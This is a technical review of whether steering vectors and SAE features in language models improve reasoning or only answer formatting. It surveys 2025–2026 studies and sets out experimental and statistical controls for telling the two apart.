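SAE features might isolate reasoning more cleanly than a difference in mean activations does. Several teams have looked for features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked what such features respond to in six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

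For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations, this activated 45% to 90% of the features, including those that responded weakly. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% responded strongly.

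Some of the remaining features could still have tracked reasoning, so the team had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, study 248 of them and write counterexamples. Some were texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and others were real reasoning reworded so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on stock openings such as "Let's break down".

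Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. SAE training penalizes having many features active at once. A recurring word like "wait" needs only one feature, but the reasoning around it varies so much that representing it would take many. The SAE can therefore keep the word and lose most of the rest. Their proof covers a simplified model, and they don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features.

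They also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the features, one at a time. The benchmarks were AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Condition | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First feature | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second feature | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third feature | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No score rose, but this is weak evidence that the features are useless. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered scores are below that, which suggests that many outputs were broken or contained no readable answer. The team tried only one strength, twice the highest activation they had seen for each feature, and a lower strength might have done less damage.

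A feature can also improve reasoning without representing it, as the opening word "To" did in Qwen. Ma and colleagues make a similar point and treat their steering test as a supplement, because a simple change of wording can improve scores on these benchmarks.

### Making a model write "Wait"

"Wait" is the best-studied word of this kind. Models trained to reason at length often write it before reconsidering a step, which researchers call backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked in its solutions to 300 problems. They made one vector by averaging the model's activations on the tokens about 8 to 13 positions before those points and subtracting the average over the whole text.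 They made a second in the same way from the base model's activations on the same solutions.

Adding either vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model write "Wait" much more often, but did not do so in the base model. The team also multiplied the base model's vector by the unembedding matrix and found that it did not directly raise the score of "wait". The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning built a backtracking process that reacts to a direction the base model already had, so the vector can trigger backtracking only in the reasoning model.

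The effect is only partly specific to this vector. The vector produced more "Wait"s than any of the five alternatives tested, including vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. But random noise also raised the count noticeably, and the text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues don't settle why. The noise may have caused small errors that the model then corrected, or many kinds of disturbance may trigger the same behavior.

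Counting words is also a rough way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength. The researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83%. They didn't measure whether the extra backtracking led to more correct answers, so the vector could be changing the model's style more than its reasoning.

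*VERS* (2026), a later experiment, suggests that steering strength matters a great deal. It turned an activation into a written description, edited the description, and turned it back into an activation. It then added the resulting change once, at a paragraph break, and checked whether the next paragraph began with doubt. Without an edit, the next paragraph did so at 8.8% of ordinary breaks and 96.5% of breaks where the model had originally written "Wait". At low strength, edits moved these rates in the intended direction, but at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so strong steering would have shown little about what the edit meant.

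Better evidence that these changes affect answers comes from reducing backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a vector that makes models more confident. Steering with it shortened responses by 8% to 20%, and Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the loss. Early backtracking therefore seems to improve accuracy, though this doesn't show that more of it would help.

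Cutting reasoning short can also help if the model is stuck. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on logic puzzles. Reasoning chains that were wrong without steering became almost 10 steps shorter on average, while those that were right became about 2 steps longer. The paper suggests that steering removes unproductive loops, and gives an example in which the model escapes one and answers correctly.

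Selection could explain some of this difference. The wrong chains probably included most of the loops, so almost any disturbance would have shortened them on average. Ending a loop before the model runs out of tokens can also raise the score just because the model then gives an answer that can be extracted.

### What a constant push can supply

Liu suggests that steering changed refusals but not diagnoses because the model decides whether to refuse at the first token, while a medical answer depends on many steps. Adding a single vector can't correct those steps once they have gone wrong. The argument applies to any fixed vector, because one set of numbers can't contain the intermediate results of every problem.

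*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured how much this missing information would help in one case. Qwen3-4B answered questions and could then change its answers after a user objected. Steering with a vector that made the model keep its answer reduced the rate of giving up right answers from 6.1% to zero. But it also reduced the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. When the researchers used the answer key to decide where to apply the vector, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. When they instead used a probe's predictions of which answers were right, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

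An edit that adapts to each activation should do better than a constant one. Liu trained a small network to compute such edits, and accuracy on the medical questions rose by 2.8 points, as 140 wrong answers became right and 104 right answers became wrong. This supports the argument only weakly. The unsteered model's accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so part of the gain could be chance.

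The reply is that a vector doesn't have to contain the steps if it can switch on a process that produces them using the numbers in the question. Sinii and colleagues' results favour this view, since a few reward-trained vectors nearly matched full RLVR on most of their models. The contrast between Ward and colleagues' two models also favours it, although that contrast concerns the word "Wait" and not accuracy. The state-tracking task is further support, because the edit supplied one bit and the model worked out everything after it.

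The results from ChainSearch and the medical study support the argument against fixed vectors. So do Du and colleagues' arithmetic features, which the trained model needed but which added little when held at a constant level. Yet these failures don't contradict the reply. The ChainSearch model was already using the only procedure it had. In the medical study, the model usually reached the right answer by its normal method and sometimes slipped. Ten prompts, including one that asked the model to check its own answer and some that gave example questions and answers without working, brought no reliable improvement either. If the slips had different causes, there was no single process that steering could switch on to prevent them.

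A fixed vector is most likely to help when many wrong answers have the same cause, such as failing to start a worked solution. It is unlikely to help when each problem needs a different correction. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids fall in between because the vectors were fixed but the timing of their use depended on the problem.

The size and simplicity of the models limit the evidence on both sides. The cleanest positive result comes from 7-billion-parameter models that learned to track artificial moves, and the cleanest negative result comes from a 3-million-parameter model that can only play a numbers game. Most of the other evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. A larger general model may have more unused procedures that a vector could switch on, but its intermediate states are much harder to check.

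## Which controls tell format from competence?

Ziyue Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that a language model answers more questions correctly when it can skip some of its layers and run others twice. They call such a schedule a program-of-layers. A small network, the router, picks a schedule for each question, while the model's weights stay frozen. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) and traced the router's gain to the format of the answers.

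This internal intervention is not a steering vector, because it changes which layers run and adds nothing to the activations. But the same mistake is possible with steering, and the checks that exposed it here also work for steering.

### A gain that one solved example removed

The original prompt told the model to write only the final answer, "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}", and generation stopped after 50 tokens. Four of the six models tested often failed to box an answer. On a mixture of 10,000 GSM8K and MATH questions, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder \boxed{ANSWER} 44% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B began to reason instead, and in 99.5% of its outputs it ran out of tokens before writing a box. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B left out the box in 98% and 43% of their outputs, respectively.

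Westerhoff and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt: "What is 1+1?", with the answer \boxed{2}. They also tried a fixed program, which is one schedule that they chose on validation questions and then applied to every test question. The table gives accuracy on the easiest level of MATH, and the change in points over three runs:

| Model and prompt | Unmodified | With router | With fixed program |
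|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original prompt | 0.9% | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, example added | 54.2% | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.7 to −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original prompt | 42.8% | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, example added | 65.8% | −15.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |

The fixed program gained more than the router wherever the router gained, so choosing a schedule for each question gave no advantage. Under the original prompt, all the gains came from questions on which the unmodified model had given no usable answer. Once the example had fixed the format, both methods only lowered accuracy.

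The replication doesn't explain all the results Li's team reported. Westerhoff and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published gains on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with either the router or a better prompt. Both models had few format failures to repair.

### Re-scoring, and outputs that nobody can read

The easiest control is to rescore the stored outputs with a lenient extractor, which gives the format share, as in Lyu's comparisons. Lyu also recommends reporting the untouched model's extraction rate, which a researcher can measure before any training or steering. If that rate is low, much of any later gain may come from better formatting.

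Re-scoring can only recover answers that the model wrote. Qwen3-8B's \boxed{ANSWER} contains no answer, and neither does a calculation that stops at the fiftieth token. Even with a lenient extractor, most of the fixed program's gain on Qwen2.5-3B would therefore have looked like better answers.

Computing accuracy only on readable outputs can mislead, because steering affects which outputs are readable. Suppose that, out of 120 questions, an unsteered model gives 110 readable answers and gets 44 right, or 40%. With a vector added, it gives 70 readable answers and gets 35 right, or 50%. Accuracy among readable outputs rises by 10 points even though the model answers 9 fewer questions correctly. This could happen if steering made outputs unreadable mostly on hard questions.

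Counting every unreadable output as wrong avoids that error but may understate how often the model reached the right answer. It is safer to also report the score with every unreadable output counted as right. In this example, the unsteered model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 45%, and the steered model's from 29% to 71%, so the ranges don't show which model is better.

Walsh and Barkett (2026) ran into this problem in *Representation Without Control*, a study of risk-taking. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes the two situations and steered with it while the model chose a wager in Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Each reply was supposed to contain exactly two integers, but at a strength of −50, 222 of 648 replies did not.

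Three other language models each wrote 216 of the prompts. Steering broke the format on 106 of Claude Sonnet's prompts and 46 of GPT-5.4's, so Sonnet's prompts made up a third of the test but only about a quarter of the correctly formatted replies. Walsh and Barkett compared each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt, which keeps this imbalance from creating a difference between steered and unsteered results by itself. The comparison can't show how steering affected choices on the prompts where it broke the format.

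At that strength, the average wager rose by 11.80 francs among all usable replies and by 7.22 francs among those with exactly two integers. The median change was zero in both groups, so the choice of subset didn't affect the conclusion that the direction doesn't control risk-taking, though it could have if the result had been closer to the borderline.

### Helping the unsteered model

The next control is to give the unsteered model any help it needs with format and check whether the vector still improves the score. This requires new outputs but no access to the model's internals. It catches failures that re-scoring misses, because the model gets another chance to state an answer.

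An instruction is the simplest form of help, but instructions can cause the problem, as the placeholder did. A solved example is often more reliable. A trivial one, such as "What is 1+1?", teaches almost no mathematics, so any gain probably comes from better layout or from finishing in time. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 10,000 questions from 22.1% to 33.7% and left LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had little trouble with the format, at about 19%. Fully worked examples can also prompt a better method, as they seemed to do on GSM8K in Du and colleagues' study, so it is best to try the trivial example first. If only the worked examples raise the score as much as the vector does, the vector is probably eliciting a method.

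A prefix, which starts the response for the model, raises the same issue. A prefix that opens the answer box leaves the model only the answer to write, whereas the word "To" started Qwen off on a solution. Under a different prompt that also asked for a box, Qwen3-8B left the box out of 91% of its outputs and scored 5.1%. When Westerhoff and colleagues began the response for it, every output had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6%. But a prefix that forces an immediate answer prevents the model from working it out in writing, which can make a capable model look weak.

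Constrained output goes further by allowing only valid answers. On MMLU-Pro, Westerhoff and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters, which left no format to repair, and the routers gained nothing. This method can still reward a preference for a particular letter. In a separate search on MMLU-Pro, they found programs that corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. When they shuffled the options among the letters, those programs did worse on the same questions than the unmodified model, because the programs had been selecting the right answer's position rather than its content.

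The steered model should get the same help, which makes four conditions: neither the vector nor the help, the vector alone, the help alone, and both. If the vector adds nothing once the help is there, the two probably fix the same failure. If it still raises accuracy, it is doing something else as well, unless the help worked poorly, which can be checked from the helped model's extraction rate. With the trivial example as help, 39% of Qwen3-32B's outputs still had no box, because the model kept running out of tokens.

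### Comparing the vector with other vectors

Any large change to the activations may alter some answers. Adding a random vector of the same length, at the same place and strength, tests whether the direction matters. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports this test on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. Average accuracy was 66.6% without steering, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with vectors taken from a language model's reasoning.

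That makes it unlikely that disturbance alone caused the 1.7-point gain, but it does little to rule out formatting as the cause. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. A random vector will therefore hardly ever push along a formatting direction, and a vector that only changed formatting would easily outscore it.

Random interventions can also change a model's behavior. Noise, for example, made Ward and colleagues' model write "Wait" more often. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attend more strongly to the instructions in its prompt, which raised compliance on IFEval from 77.5% to 81.8%. Doing the same for random words in the prompt raised it to 79.2%, about 40% of the gain from targeting the instructions. We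 would need several random draws to judge whether such a figure is typical.

*Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, a 2025 forum post, reports a steering gain without these comparisons. Its author subtracted a small Llama model's activations on memory questions from those on reasoning questions, then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose above that of the instruction-tuned version and came close to the 23% of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The author acknowledges that the experiment did not test random vectors, the reasoning activations alone, or the memory activations alone, and that equal gains from random vectors would count heavily against the post's claim.

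This is a good list, but every item on it concerns the vector rather than the scoring. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so a model that starts naming any letter at all will go from zero to at least 10% on the questions it had left unanswered. With scores this low, that could be a large part of the gain. The post gives no extraction rates, which would be quicker to check than any of the missing baselines.

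#### A vector made only of format

A more informative comparison is a vector built to impose the benchmark's format and nothing else. Stolfo and colleagues' method can supply one. Apply it to the instruction to box the answer, scale the resulting average difference in activations to length 1, and call this vector u. Their formula for the strength is

c = z̄ − h·u

where h is the current activation and z̄ is the average of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. Adding cu then moves each activation as far along u as the instruction normally would, and no further.

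If the format vector raises strict accuracy as much as the vector under test, better formatting is enough to explain the gain. The comparison is fair only if both vectors produce boxed answers equally often. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors often failed to make the model follow the instruction, and a format vector that rarely produces a box will score lower than one that does so more often, even if neither improves any answers. The opposite error is also possible. Boxes are common in worked solutions, so a request for one may also prompt careful working, and a supposed format vector could then change how the model solves the problem.

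Kang and Kim's benchmark GSM8K-Format is a useful place for this comparison because it scores the two outcomes separately. The model must put its working and its answer to a GSM8K problem into a JSON record. Format accuracy requires the whole output to be a valid record with nothing around it, while task accuracy requires only the right number. They compared their own method with two others, PASTA and SpotLight, all of which strengthen attention to the instructions rather than adding a vector:

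| Method | Format accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, default settings | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |

Format and correctness can move in opposite directions. If they were independent from question to question, tuned SpotLight would raise strict accuracy from about 65% to 75% while giving fewer right answers. Examples in the prompt did as well as the best internal method on both measures, so a study that omitted these examples would have overrated the intervention.

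#### Taking the format out

Once u exists, one can also remove it from the vector under test, v:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

The remainder v′ has no component along u, so if it still raises lenient accuracy, the gain doesn't depend on that component. If the gain disappears, the component was necessary, at least at that strength. Projection also shortens the vector. When the cosine similarity between v and u is 0.6, v′ has only 80% of v's length. Restoring the original length, or testing v at 80% strength, helps separate the effect of removing format from the effect of shortening the vector.

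*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) projected problem-specific content out of a reasoning vector and scored each output by its last \boxed{}. The projection should make the vector more general, but any part of the vector that encourages boxed answers would remain and still raise the score.

Even a clean projection removes only the formats used to build u. A model may have several directions that lead to a boxed answer, or to any stated answer, and later layers can turn a seemingly unrelated direction into a change of layout. The wrapper rate under v′ shows whether the projection worked.

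#### Reading the vector as words

Multiplying a steering vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes. This takes seconds and needs no text generation. Stolfo and colleagues' JSON vector promoted brackets and the word "json", and their bullet-list vector promoted asterisks and bullets. If a supposed reasoning vector promoted `\boxed{`, it might be raising the score by changing the answer's format rather than by improving the reasoning.

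The tokens a vector promotes can also suggest the wrong effect. The vector for answering in Urdu promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with the language but aren't part of the instruction. Vectors made from requests to avoid a word promoted that word, and adding them made the model more likely to use it. To suppress the word, Stolfo and colleagues had to subtract a vector for including it.

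A reading that shows nothing recognisable is even harder to interpret. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the unembedding matrix to activations at every layer and counted how often the top token was the right answer. Across 24 simple two-answer concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer strongly predicted how well steering would work, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Yet in the early and middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the reading showed nothing recognisable for any of Billa's five broader tasks. On one of them, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network recovered the answer 91% of the time at layer 5, where the direct reading never did.

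An unreadable vector may therefore still carry information. Billa's tests also end after one token, but a vector that starts a worked solution can affect the answer mainly through the text the model writes later. Sinii and colleagues' strongest vectors were in the middle layers, where this kind of reading is least reliable.

### Changing the length, the format and the sign

A vector can raise accuracy by making a model finish within its token limit. The control is to rerun the model with and without the vector under a generous limit. On ASDiv, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.4% with 50 tokens and 89.8% with 512, more than the 78.1% that Li's team reported with the router. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that the longer limit also gives the model room to reason, so this isn't a fair comparison of prompts. It does show that the model scored low because of the limit,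 not because it couldn't do the arithmetic.

If longer outputs earn more points for reasons other than competence, the steered and unsteered outputs have to match in length. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for conciseness. In one example, raising its strength from 0 to 20 and then 40 cut a film plot from 324 words to 81 and then 23. A researcher could use such a vector to match the unsteered outputs to the length of the steered ones, although shortening an argument may also remove steps it needs.

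Asking for the answer in a different format tests whether a vector's benefit depends on the original one. If a vector developed with boxed answers also raises accuracy when the prompt asks for a number in words on the last line, it probably does more than make the model box its answers. The unsteered model has to be tested with the same new prompt, because some formats are harder than others. If the gain disappears, the result is less conclusive. The Llama vectors that Sinii and colleagues transferred helped with answer tags but not with boxes, but this could be because the vectors depended on the old prompt, not because they only improved formatting.

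For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent control is to change what the answer labels mean. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested the same vectors with the original labels, reversed labels, answers written out directly, and arbitrary labels, and compared each with five random vectors of equal length. The standardized effects were 4.9, 0.0, 5.5 and 4.7, respectively. If a vector affected only the choice of meaning, reversing the labels would have left its effect unchanged. If it affected only the choice of label, the effect would have been equally large in the opposite direction. The zero suggests that the vectors did some of both and the two effects cancelled out, which a test with only the original labels would not have shown.

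Removing a direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. Removing a pure formatting direction should lower only strict accuracy, while removing one that the model uses to start its working should lower lenient accuracy too. Adding the direction is still needed as a separate test, because the two tests can give different results, as they did for Du and colleagues' arithmetic features. Removing random directions as well shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from general damage to the model.

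Reversing the sign is easier and tests something slightly different. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) combined it with two other checks on a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Subtracting the vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41, random vectors of equal length changed nothing, and steered outputs on creative prompts stayed fluent but grew from 49 to 57 tokens. Walsh and Barkett's direction failed the sign test because the average wager rose both ways, by about 7 francs at a strength of +50 and about 12 at −50. A vector that has the same effect with either sign is probably just disturbing the model. But a model can respond to only one sign for ordinary reasons, such as already boxing every answer and so being unable to box more.

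### Many attempts at the repaired questions

The most resource-intensive control uses the questions that the model gets wrong without the vector and right with it. The researcher keeps the format help in place and samples the unsteered model many times on each of these questions. Only questions that the model never solves by sound steps are candidates for new competence.

Short answers make this test too easy to pass. A model that gets the right number by luck in 1% of its attempts has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. Lucky guesses are even more likely on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, Westerhoff and colleagues trained a router that proposed five programs per question, three of which each gave the same letter almost every time. The router's pass@5 was no better than the score from combining the unmodified model's answer with four fixed letters.

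Something similar may have happened with numbers. On the easiest level of Westerhoff and colleagues' own question set, Qwen3-8B normally solved 49% of the questions, but a search through up to 200 programs per question found one that gave the right answer for 88.5%. The search used the answer key, and the outputs were too short to contain much reasoning to check. Across six models, the search corrected 64% of the wrong answers that were related to the right one, for instance by being close in value, and 41% of the unrelated ones. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most programs slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached. Some may only have changed a nearly correct number to the correct one.

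Reading the reasoning is the best way to catch lucky answers. A rougher check is to score the samples for one question against the answer to another question of the same kind. If they match that answer nearly as often as they match their own, pass@k is mostly counting lucky hits. This check probably underestimates luck, because wrong answers tend to be closer to the right answer for their own question than to the answer for another.

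The choice of questions also needs care when outputs are sampled. Suppose a steering vector has no effect, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each question with or without it. After one run with the vector and one without, steering will seem to have repaired about a quarter of the questions and spoiled another quarter. If the unsteered model later solves the repaired ones, the vector will appear to have elicited an ability the model already had, even though it did nothing. Sampling the steered model again on the same questions shows whether its success was due to chance.

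### How many questions are enough

Many of the experiments on steering use so few questions that these controls can't give a clear answer. With 120 questions and an accuracy near 0.3, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 120) = 0.082

or about 8 points in either direction. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, the margin is about 12 points.

Both conditions normally use the same questions, so a paired test is better. McNemar's exact test takes the answers that changed and compares the split between improved and worsened ones with fair coin flips. If 15 answers go from wrong to right and 8 go from right to wrong, the p-value is twice the chance of at least 15 heads in 23 flips, or 0.21. This is no evidence of an improvement, although accuracy has risen by almost 6 points.

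Du and colleagues' steered model got 7 more answers right on what appear to be 120 questions. It could have corrected 15 answers and spoiled 8, or corrected 7 and spoiled none, in which case the p-value would be 0.016. The published totals fit both cases, which is a good reason to release results for each question. A study would need roughly 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with the 15-to-8 pattern.

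Sampling more answers to the same questions only partly makes up for having few questions. Eight answers to each of 120 questions are not 960 independent observations, because a model that answers a question correctly once is likely to do so again. For example, one study rewrote 100 GSM8K questions 50 times each, with new names and numbers, and reported that models consistently did worse on the new versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models with a method that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and only 8 showed a significant change. In half of those 8, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the larger numbers in the rewritten questions.

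Their model adapts easily to steering:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × steered + u_q

Here "steered" is 1 with the vector and 0 without it, u_q is the difficulty of question q, and b is the effect of interest. To estimate the uncertainty in b, they repeatedly drew whole questions at random, each with all its answers, and refitted the model. This avoids treating the answers to one question as independent evidence.

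Trying several settings also raises the chance of a false positive. If a vector does nothing, four independent tests at the 5% level still give at least one significant result 19% of the time. Choosing the layer and strength on questions that aren't used in the final test avoids this. Researchers who have to report every setting can use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Długosz and colleagues applied it across models.

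These controls don't account for variation between repeated runs of a method. On one level of MATH, the router's gain for Qwen2.5-3B ranged from 0.7 to 13.5 points across random seeds for the search, and it varied by 6 points when only the router's training seed changed. A vector trained or computed from a random sample of prompts may vary in the same way, so the tests should include at least a few versions of it.

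With enough questions, the combined results permit these conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Strict accuracy rises, lenient accuracy doesn't | Format gain |
| Accuracy rises only among readable outputs | None, until the unreadable outputs are accounted for |
| Gain disappears with a trivial example or a longer token limit | The vector repaired missing or unfinished answers |
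| Random vectors of equal length give the same gain | The direction isn't specific |
| A format vector with the same wrapper rate gives the same strict gain | Formatting is enough to explain the gain |
| Multiple-choice gain disappears when the options are shuffled | The vector favours a letter or position |
| Lenient gain survives format help, and worked examples match it | Probably elicitation |
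| Unsteered model solves the repaired questions in k attempts, by valid steps | Elicitation |
| Unsteered model fails in many attempts with help, and the steered model succeeds repeatedly by valid steps | Competence, relative to the prompts and number of attempts tried |
| Corrected and spoiled answers split as coin flips might | No evidence of a change in accuracy |
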